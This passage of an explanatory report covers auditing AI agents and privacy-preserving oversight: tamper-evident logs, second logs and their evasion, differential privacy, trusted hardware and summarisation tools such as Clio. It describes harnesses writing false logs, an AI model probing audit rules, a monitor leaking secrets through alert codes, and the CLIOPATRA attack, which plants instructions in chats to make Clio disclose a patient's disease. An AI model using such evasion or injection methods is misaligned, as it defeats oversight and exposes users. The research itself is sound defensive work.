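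Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the harness, the software that runs an agent. The harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the only log. The team gave aider, a coding tool, a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it had to, because aider calculated the hashes from the false text. A "tamper-proof" log therefore does not, on its own, show that its records were true when written. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

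Events also go missing from logs when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply if the model sends several tool calls at once, and it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 had logs that looked complete but contained this kind of gap or a similar one.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 logs and asked AI models to identify the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The changes had first passed a test meant to ensure they were hard to spot, so cruder forgeries would be easier to catch.

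A second log outside the harness's control worked. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Simple rules compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations in new runs with a model from another company. It reported no false inventions in 84 unaltered logs, but it found real gaps in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent's rejected replies.

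The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to beat them. It never succeeded with newly written text, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log got through. A one-line repair blocked these attempts but caused some false alarms. In a harder test, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same report in its log. The model traffic therefore contained the false report too. The outside log exposed it only because it had also recorded the test program's exit code, which showed the failure.

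The tasks were short, at most seven minutes each. The method assumes that the harness can't reach the model by another route and that whoever keeps the outside log is honest. Dai and colleagues could check the second assumption for one set of runs, because the model provider had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. The bank may not be able to make that check. Its AI company supplies the agent and runs the monitor, so the company's copies aren't independent of the party under audit, and under zero data retention they wouldn't exist. The bank would probably have to keep the second log itself, at a gateway that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

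### When records can support a claim

Nian and colleagues say an auditor must be able to establish five things about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They argue that each can fail while the other four hold, so an audit needs them all. This follows partly from their definitions, because they define an audit verdict in five parts and assign one requirement to each. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof the list is complete. It is still a good checklist, and it covers things engineers tend to leave out of logs, such as retries and refused approvals.

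Their definition of an auditable system has a weakness, however. A system qualifies if it passes thresholds chosen for that deployment, but they give no guidance on how high those thresholds should be. A log that captures 95% of an agent's actions might pass. That would be enough to investigate many incidents, but not to show that the agent always obeyed a rule, because it might have broken the rule in the other 5%.

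Zhao deals with claims about every action and allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent logs its own actions, a separate server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no approval, and this contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the verdict is undecidable. The agent's log is signed, chained and valid, but it lists three emails where the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

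According to Zhao, supporting such a claim requires three things. Evidence outside the audited party's own log must be able to reveal an unrecorded action. An independent record must show that a person approved each action, including details such as the recipient and the attachment. The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity.

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The agent's log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both. An auditor who reads only that log would be wrong about the second history if they answered "supported" and wrong about the first if they answered "contradicted", so the only answer that is never wrong is "undecidable". Similarly, if only the agent's own software records an approval click, the log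 could look the same even if nobody had clicked.

The argument is valid but strict, because it rejects any method that could be wrong in even one possible history. Financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao sets both practices aside. If the bank compares the agent's log with its gateway's for 1,000 random sessions and finds no discrepancy, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of sessions have one. That is useful evidence, although at 100,000 sessions a day it still allows for nearly 300 with discrepancies. Sampling therefore loosens the "every" requirement, but the bank still needs an independent record, in this case the gateway's log, to make the comparison.

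Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. A faulty or dishonest harness could do both. Allowing for invented actions adds histories that the auditor has to rule out, so it cannot make a previously unsupported claim supportable. But it does weaken some of the evidence that contradicts a claim. If the agent's log may contain invented emails, an entry alone cannot prove a violation, and the auditor also needs the gateway to identify the sender.

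The impossibility no longer holds if the agent cannot act without leaving an independent record, for example because its only network connection runs through the bank's gateway. An auditor has to inspect the bank's systems directly to find out whether this is the case. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest remote attestation as a way to show that a gateway is running the right code, though they explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals.

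Evidence of approval may be the hardest to obtain in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, confirm that the person had delegated them, and contest them afterwards. Even a perfect approval record cannot prove that the person understood what they were approving.

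### Deleting the content and keeping the record

A hash chain seems to conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure, because removing a customer's data from an old entry breaks the chain. The solution is to keep the data out of the chain from the beginning. The operator stores the content elsewhere, together with a salt, which is a long random number made for that one entry. The log contains only the salted digest:

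d = H(salt ‖ content)

While the content and salt exist, an auditor can recalculate d and confirm that the content is authentic. When the content is due for deletion, the operator destroys it and the salt. The digest stays in the log, so the chain remains valid and still shows that an entry existed at that position.

The salt matters because hashes are quick to calculate. If the bank logged the plain hash of a nine-digit customer number, anyone with the log could hash all one billion possibilities on a laptop within minutes and see which one matched. Dates of birth, salaries and phone numbers have the same problem. A random 16-byte salt makes the search infeasible, provided the operator stores it separately from the log and never reuses it.

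Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event, store them apart from the chain, and propose to erase them by destroying the keys. But the log keeps an unsalted hash of the unencrypted contents, so someone who knows most of an event could still guess the rest and check the guess against the hash.

Their keys also complicate deletion. One master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and that key generates the keys for individual events. Deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event, because the operator can regenerate that key from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. To erase one customer's event, the operator would have to replace both the batch key and the master secret and re-encrypt whatever it wants to keep. A separate random key for each event would avoid this, but the operator would have many more keys to manage.

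Destroying the content and salt may not remove all personal data from an entry. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data, which identifies a person only in combination with other information, as personal data. European regulators have generally treated hashed identifiers as pseudonymised, so a salted digest probably remains personal data while the operator holds the salt. The argument that the digest is anonymous is much stronger once the operator has destroyed the salt and every copy of the content, but the entry may still contain a time, a file number or an employee's name that identifies someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the legal effect of destroying keys depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily the remaining details identify a person. They don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

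Deletion also has a drawback for the people it protects. Suppose a mortgage applicant keeps a copy of a conversation in which the bank's agent gave her bad advice. Once the bank destroys the salt, she can't prove that her copy matches the log.

### The cost of a complete log

A log that records everything an auditor might need is also attractive to thieves. For the bank's coding agent, it would put the model's reasoning, passwords and customer data in one place. An independent second log adds to the data that could be stolen. The one Dai and colleagues kept was slightly larger than the logs it checked, and nearly three times their size in its stored form.

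The easiest protection is to record less. Bindschaedler and colleagues log only the action the model proposed and leave out its reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator could then see that the agent tried to delete a table, but not whether it had misunderstood the request or was following instructions planted by an attacker. Zhao recommends that a second log keep only the fields that the decision rule needs.

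Field encryption keeps the information but makes it unreadable without a key. If each event has its own key, the bank can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But the auditor has to know which three to ask for and can't search the rest for a pattern. This seriously limits the auditor's ability to detect misuse such as click fraud, which no single exchange reveals.

The bank can also restrict access by purpose, for example by opening session logs only to investigate an incident. Investigators then need permission, which takes time. If the person who grants it is also responsible for the monitor, they have a reason to refuse, so an outside auditor would need a right of access that doesn't depend on that person's approval.

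Expiry limits how much a thief can steal at once, but it also removes evidence of problems discovered late. If only flagged sessions were kept for longer, evidence of the monitor's worst errors would expire first, because the dangerous actions it missed are in the unflagged sessions. Keeping a random sample of unflagged sessions as well would reduce this problem. To guard against abuse of expiry, Crosby and Wallach's system lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

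How much the bank can safely leave out depends on the rule the auditor is checking. In Zhao's email example, the auditor compares the hash of the attachment a person approved with the hash of the one the gateway delivered, without opening either. But hashes can't show whether an email disclosed something that identifies a customer. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check from structured fields, and they leave open which privacy techniques would preserve enough evidence for an audit. Many of a monitor's decisions can't be checked from structured fields. For example, whether an engineer who typed "clean up" had agreed to an overwrite depends on what those words meant in context, so an investigator has to read them to judge whether the flag was right.

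## Ways to analyse data without exposing it

If the bank hires an auditor to read disputed sessions, one more party can leak or misuse them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the recursive oversight problem. Some techniques reduce it through input privacy, which lets someone process data without being able to read it. Others offer output privacy, which stops people from inferring the underlying data from a result. Few techniques do both, so an operator may have to combine several.

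### Differential privacy

Suppose the AI company publishes how many of the bank's engineers had a command blocked this week. If the count is 41, a colleague who knows about 40 of them and can rule out everyone else except Maria can infer that Maria was the 41st.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's data replaced. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

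Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much one person's data can matter. At ε = 0 it has no effect on the result. At ε = 1, it can make any given result at most 2.7 times as likely. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the "risk multiplier", because the same limit applies to anything bad that might happen to Maria as a consequence of the publication.

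One engineer can change a count of engineers by at most 1. To protect her, the company adds to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The probability density of publishing y is proportional to e^(−ε|y−40|) if the true count is 40, and to e^(−ε|y−41|) if it is 41. The distances from y to 40 and to 41 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

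The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). At ε = 1 and t = 3 this is about 5%, so the published count is within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count over 40,000 developers, but it makes a count over a team of five useless. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* notes that the method hides small groups by design. This can hinder audits. If the monitor kept misreading comments from the four engineers who write in Hungarian, the noise would probably hide the problem.

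The guarantee also depends on what the company counts. If it counts blocked sessions and one engineer can account for 20 of them, it needs noise of scale 20/ε to protect her. Noise of scale 1/ε would protect only a single session.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee further, because the values of ε add up. Thirty daily counts at ε = 1 give a total of 30 for the month, and e^30 is about ten trillion. To keep the monthly total at 1, the company would have to publish each count at ε = 1/30, with errors of up to about 90. Simple addition overstates the loss, and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) reviews a more exact way to track it. The bank learns very little from the claim "we use differential privacy" until it knows the total ε and whether it applies to a person or a session. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible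 to re-identify anybody, which differential privacy does not guarantee. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers how to evaluate such claims.

In the standard set-up Su describes, a trusted curator holds the raw data. Differential privacy limits what other people can learn from the published results, but the AI company would still have every session on its servers. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. Su gives the example of a study linking smoking to lung cancer, which suggests something about a smoker's health whether or not he took part.

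### The limit on detecting one person

The same definition limits how well a differentially private system can catch an offender. Suppose Sam, an engineer, might be using the coding agent to steal customer records. Let D′ be the dataset in which his sessions are harmless and D the one in which he is stealing, with everybody else's data unchanged. Let S be the set of results in which the system raises an alarm about Sam. The definition then becomes

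detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

At ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate is at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 13.6%, so the system would miss at least 86% of people like Sam. A better classifier can't raise that limit, because it follows from the privacy guarantee alone.

Applying the definition to the results without an alarm gives another limit, which takes over when ε is large:

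detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false alarm rate)

*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) combines both limits in one formula for the lowest possible miss rate, though the printed formula has "min" where it should have "max". The formula also covers a common, weaker version of differential privacy with a small extra allowance δ, which can raise the detection rate slightly. The limits below are for δ = 0.

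| ε | Risk multiplier e^ε | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 36.9% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.3% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the system could catch nearly everybody, but it would offer very little privacy, because one person's data could make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. No choice of ε avoids this trade-off, because a system that can tell whether Sam is stealing has learned something about Sam.

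Groups are easier to detect than individuals. If k people change their behaviour together, the limit on how much the probability of any result can change rises from a factor of e^ε to e^(kε). Suppose 20 accounts start the same attack and the number of accounts with a blocked database export rises from 40 to 60. Noise of about 3 accounts won't hide that increase. The AI company would know that something was going on, but not which accounts to close.

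Differential privacy suits usage statistics. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a Google system that uses it for this purpose. Language models interpret the raw data on protected hardware, and only totals with added noise leave that hardware.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that protecting everybody equally is incompatible with finding targets, so they propose protecting only people who aren't targets. Their examples of targets are terrorists and infected patients in a network of contacts. An investigator can check whether someone is a target, but each check takes resources, so the algorithm has to choose whom to check. It starts with a known target and works through that person's contacts. When it runs out of leads, it scores everyone else by how close they are to the known targets, adds Laplace noise to the scores, and checks people in the order of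 their noisy scores. It publishes only confirmed targets, and the published list reveals little about the contacts of anyone who isn't a target. On two large social networks, the algorithm found almost as many targets as a version without noise.

An AI company could use a method like this to trace accounts connected to a known fraud ring. But the guarantee covers only what the list reveals to others, so the investigator still sees the whole network and looks into innocent people. The method also assumes that a check settles whether somebody is a target. But with an AI monitor, whether the engineer did anything wrong is often in dispute.

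### Trusted execution environments

A monitor has to read a single session to act on it. A trusted execution environment lets it do this while keeping the session hidden from the people who run the server. On an ordinary cloud machine, anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read their memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains how the chip maker AMD tries to prevent this. The processor encrypts the protected machine's memory and keeps a table of who owns each part of it, so the hypervisor cannot read or alter it.

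The bank also needs to know that the right program is running in there. Remote attestation provides a signed statement from the hardware about the code it has loaded. At the bank, the process might work like this:

1. The AI company gives the monitor's code, model and instructions to a reviewer whom the bank trusts. The reviewer inspects them and records their hash.
2. The company starts the monitor in a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes what it has loaded and signs a report containing that hash, a random number the bank has just sent, and a public key created inside the environment.
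3. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the hash against the approved one. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. The bank uses the public key to send the monitor a key for decrypting the sessions.
5. The monitor reads the sessions and gives the AI company only a category and a severity, such as "data theft, high". The bank gets the full alert.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar exchange that also protects the AI company. The model's weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds, so whoever owns the server can't copy them. Large models also need graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them too.

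OpenAI is testing a monitor that, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), shows it only an alert's category and severity. The announcement does not mention a trusted execution environment. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company has begun a pilot that runs its main models in attested environments.

A narrow output limits leaks but doesn't rule them out. With ten categories and four severities, each alert has 40 possible values and can carry about five bits of information. A dishonest monitor could encode a random 16-character password in its alerts and leak it in about 20 sessions. The bank might notice the strange alerts, but the reviewer in step 1 is the better protection and should look for code that does this.

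Attestation can't replace that review, because it shows only which code is running. A monitor that flagged every session written in Turkish would pass attestation as easily as a fair one. To find out how often the monitor is wrong, somebody has to test it on sessions where the correct verdict is known. The hash must also cover everything that affects the monitor's behaviour. If the company can load new instructions after attestation, a matching hash is weak evidence of what the monitor will flag.

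The bank also has to trust the hardware, and researchers keep finding ways to break its protections. *XCA* describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small, cheap circuit board can make some writes to memory disappear, which is enough to forge reports on Intel's system. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can extract data from protected AMD machines using traces left in the processor's cache. The connection is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, which found that an attacker can divert a client to a compromised machine while the client believes it has verified a genuine one. None of the seven ways Sardar's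 team tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

Chip makers can fix some of these flaws, and a customer can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fixes. But most of the attacks require control of the server or physical access to it, and the AI company or its cloud host has both. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes the aim as keeping data from the provider even if the provider has full administrator access. A bank should treat that as a goal. Today's protection is still valuable because a curious employee can no longer just open a session and would have to mount a deliberate attack, which takes skill and may leave evidence.

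### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data or relying on a chip maker. Suppose three banks use the same monitor and want to know how many dangerous actions it missed in total, but none will reveal its own number. The monitor missed 12 at bank A, 7 at bank B and 20 at bank C. Each bank splits its number into three random-looking shares, one for each bank, that add up to the number if you keep only the last two digits of the sum.

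| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's number | 47 | 80 | 85 | 12 |
| Bank B's number | 31 | 90 | 86 | 07 |
| Bank C's number | 64 | 15 | 41 | 20 |
| Total of the shares received | 42 | 85 | 12 | 39 |

Each bank adds up the shares it received and announces the last two digits of the total. The announced numbers add up to 139, and the last two digits of that sum give the answer, 39, which is 12 + 7 + 20. Nobody has seen another bank's number, and a single share reveals nothing about it.

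Banks A and B could still work out C's number by subtracting their own numbers from the total of 39. No protocol that reveals the exact total can prevent this. The banks could add differentially private noise to the total, but with only three participants, the noise might make it too inaccurate to be useful. The method also can't detect a bank that enters a false number.

A monitor can run the same way. The bank would supply the session, the AI company would supply the model, and together they would compute whether to flag the session without either seeing the other's input. The method could also help outside evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that an evaluator often has to hide its test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train a model on them, while the developer wants to hide the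 model.

The main obstacle to multi-party computation is the amount of communication it requires. Each party can add shares on its own, but multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. According to Bluemke and colleagues, multi-party computation needs less calculation but far more communication than homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data.

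Multi-party computation is practical for adding up error counts, but it is still a poor fit for having a large model read every session. In *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to produce one token. At that speed, a monitor that answered "block" or "allow" for 100,000 sessions a day would need about 350 sets of machines running around the clock, even if every session were very short. Methods have improved since then, but coding sessions are long and the best monitors use larger models.

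### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a customer at a bar who has to prove her age by showing a driving licence, which also gives her name and address. With a suitable proof, the barman could confirm that she is old enough to drink without learning anything else.

An AI company could use such proofs when an engineer disputes a flag. It would first publish a commitment to the monitor, such as a salted hash of its weights and instructions. It would then prove that this monitor produced the flag when given the engineer's session. The engineer would know that the company had used the same monitor on her as on everyone else, without the company having to publish instructions that attackers could exploit.

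To make the proof, the company turns the monitor's calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges then test the equations. If the company cheated anywhere, the proof would almost certainly fail this test. Random masking keeps the values secret. The guarantee depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the company or its hardware.

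The company has to know the session's contents to make the proof, so this technique hides nothing from the operator. It also can't show that the session is genuine unless the proof refers to a digest recorded in a tamper-evident log when the session took place. Like attestation, it doesn't show whether the flag was right.

In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, one machine could prove about 96 decisions a day. That might be enough for the flags that engineers appeal, but covering all 100,000 sessions would take more than 1,000 machines. Longer sessions and larger models would require even more.

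### OpenAI's case for private oversight

Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk listed by the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption, trusted hardware and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. Tetali adds that customers can audit these protections, whereas with a written policy they have to take the company's word. The talk disputes the common view that safety and privacy are a trade-off, which assumes that a provider needs broad access to users' data to keep them safe.

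The argument is strongest for customers who refuse to let a provider keep their data. OpenAI says that its existing safeguards for these customers check each interaction separately, so they can miss an attack spread over many requests. If better privacy technology leads a bank to accept a monitor that connects those requests, safety improves. The argument is weaker for customers whose data the provider can already read, because privacy technology removes access that staff use to find and correct mistakes. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make the argument, since it sells to companies with strict confidentiality rules. The talk's abstract gives no error rates but lists several difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

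Appeals are difficult because the AI company can't see what it flagged. Sumers and colleagues' transcript monitor relies on staff who read the cited exchanges before they act. Staff who see only "data theft, high" can't tell a thief from an engineer testing the bank's defences. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant content when they appeal. This helps an honest bank, but an engineer who disagrees with the bank can't choose to share it, and a dishonest customer could share only the parts that make it look innocent. The company would also struggle to measure its monitor's false positive rate on real traffic, because it would find out whether a flag was correct only if the customer contested it.

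When a monitor misses something, no flag shows which session to open. Normally, the AI company's staff could search old sessions for the same pattern. In a private system, they would have to write a search program, get the bank to approve it and run it in the protected environment. This works only if the bank has kept the sessions. The EU's AI Act allows as little as two days for the first report of some incidents, so the parties would need to agree on a procedure beforehand. They could, for example, split an emergency key between the bank and an outside auditor, so that neither could open a session alone.

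Any change to the monitor changes its hash, so the bank has to approve each new version before releasing any keys. If attackers discover a way past the monitor, the AI company will want to fix the flaw immediately, but a careful review could take days. The bank could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance to accept any version the company signs, but attestation would then show only that the company had signed the code, and the bank would have to trust the company again. A compromise is to require the company to enter every version in a public, tamper-evident log before running it. A harmful version could still run for a few days, but the company couldn't later deny having used it.

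## Tests of tools that summarise use without showing conversations

An AI company can learn how people use its model by having a language model, rather than staff, read conversations and write up the patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was the first full public description of such a tool. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it began letting outside researchers choose the questions. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built similar tools.

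Most of these tools lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. They instruct language models to leave out private details, and they publish only what many people have in common. Only testing can show how well these measures protect privacy.

### From conversations to clusters

Suppose a user called Elena asks Claude for help with a letter to her bank about mortgage payments she missed after a cancer diagnosis. In the version that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Clio would process her conversation like this:

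1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Each answer is a "facet". The model's instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names, contact details and other identifying information. Elena's facet might be "to draft a letter to a lender about missed payments". Ordinary code works out simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
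2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a short name and a two-sentence description that fit this cluster and not its neighbours.
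5. A model rates the description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes the cluster if the rating is below 3.

Clio then arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $49 to process 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each.

### How accurate the summaries are

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio describes usage correctly. They had Claude write 19,476 conversations, in 15 languages and 20 broad categories, so that they knew the topic of each one. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, then received the list and matched each cluster to one. It put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at 93%. On a second set of conversations, about harmful topics such as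 making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%.

This test was easier than real use, because Clio had the correct list of categories for the final step and each conversation was written to fit one of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, but the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster. But Tamkin and colleagues also checked real conversations by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

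Those figures apply only to conversation topics. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them for questions that take more judgement, such as whether a user was upset or whether Claude behaved badly. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question calls for one.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. To protect users' privacy, the groups saw only clusters and counts. This made mistakes hard to find, because they couldn't check an odd result against the conversations behind it. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of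 Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

### How much private detail survives

Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy with the same 1-to-5 scale that Clio uses for its final check. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which means they could identify a person or a specific small group. After the first summary, 1.5% scored that low, and none of the cluster descriptions scored below 4.

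That last result comes from a small number of clusters. The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. Its cost estimates assume 100 conversations per cluster, which would make 50 or 250 clusters. If no leaks were found in 50 clusters, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 1.2% if there were 250.

A model also did the scoring. To check it, the team took 607 harmless cluster descriptions and made another 630 by inserting invented private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. The model classified 98% of the 1,237 correctly. This is good evidence that it can spot a name or an address, but weaker evidence that it can spot ordinary facts that identify somebody only when combined.

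Clio can fail to remove even people's names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. Albanir, for example, is a Brazilian name that a model can mistake for a reference to Albania. Clio's first step leaked 3.9% of these names. The rate rose to 18.2% when the user had also asked Claude to keep the word intact even if it looked like a typo, apparently because the summarising model followed that request. Common American first names leaked about 7.6% of the time with or without the request, mostly because some of them, like Austin, are also places.

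Later steps can still remove a leaked name before an analyst sees it, so 18.2% is not the share that Clio would publish. But the final check was more lenient with unusual names. It gave summaries that leaked them an average score of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for summaries that leaked common names. Pham and colleagues add that the published prompt for cluster descriptions contains no instruction to omit private information, although the Clio paper says there is one. The instruction may be among the criteria for that prompt that the paper doesn't print.

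Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has no formal guarantee, and say that one is difficult to apply to free text. Their evidence covers the conversations they tested, when nobody was trying to defeat the system. A formal guarantee would also hold for data an attacker had tampered with.

### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

A minimum group size protects Elena only if the other people in her cluster are independent of each other. Suppose the minimum is 50 and an attacker submits 49 conversations that closely resemble hers. The cluster is now large enough to publish, but the attacker wrote every conversation in it except hers. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, calls this "a new and clever take on an old attack".

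In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed 1,000 real chats from WildChat with a chat about an invented patient, and repeated this for 100 patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the patient had. The attacker planted chats that repeated the known facts, so that k-means would group them with the patient's chat. The planted chats also contained instructions for Clio's models to name the disease in the cluster description.

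The researchers ran Clio with four families of models. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right disease 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Disease correctly identified | Cases where the attacker could tell the attack had worked | Correct in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

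The first column of results comes from an attacker who used a language model to interpret the descriptions, and the other two from a simple text search. With Claude, the model Anthropic uses, the attack raised the average accuracy of the guesses only from 22% to 39%. More seriously, the attacker knew the disease for certain for 17 of the 100 patients.

In a further test, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that gave away a disease. It gave the top score to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common information. A variant aimed at programmers recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 chats, although those users had asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which may have helped keep the key in the first summary.

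The attack gets harder as the data grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed with certainty fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000. Random sampling is a bigger obstacle. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and Elena's has a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled too. Anthropic also keeps the sampling dates secret until a study is over. It considers the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

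Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send huge numbers of automated conversations. The risk to an ordinary user still looks small, but if it is, that is largely because of sampling and secrecy, since the attack got past the instructions, the group-size requirement and the final check.

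Anthropic commissioned an outside privacy audit of the pilot. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the finished clusters. It couldn't identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the description. Because the team started from finished clusters, the audit didn't test attacks that involve planting conversations.

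### Larger groups and fixed labels

After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. A higher minimum makes an attack harder, but it also hides more of the small topics that researchers may want to study. Even with a minimum, readers can sometimes work out a hidden figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The tool hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

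Another defence is to search for secrets by their format. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted secrets in conversations and found them in 50 of 52 clusters when the tool built its summaries from examples. A minimum cluster size of 25 and automatic removal of text that matched known patterns reduced that number to zero. Pattern matching works for phone numbers and access keys, but not for Elena's diagnosis, which has no special format.

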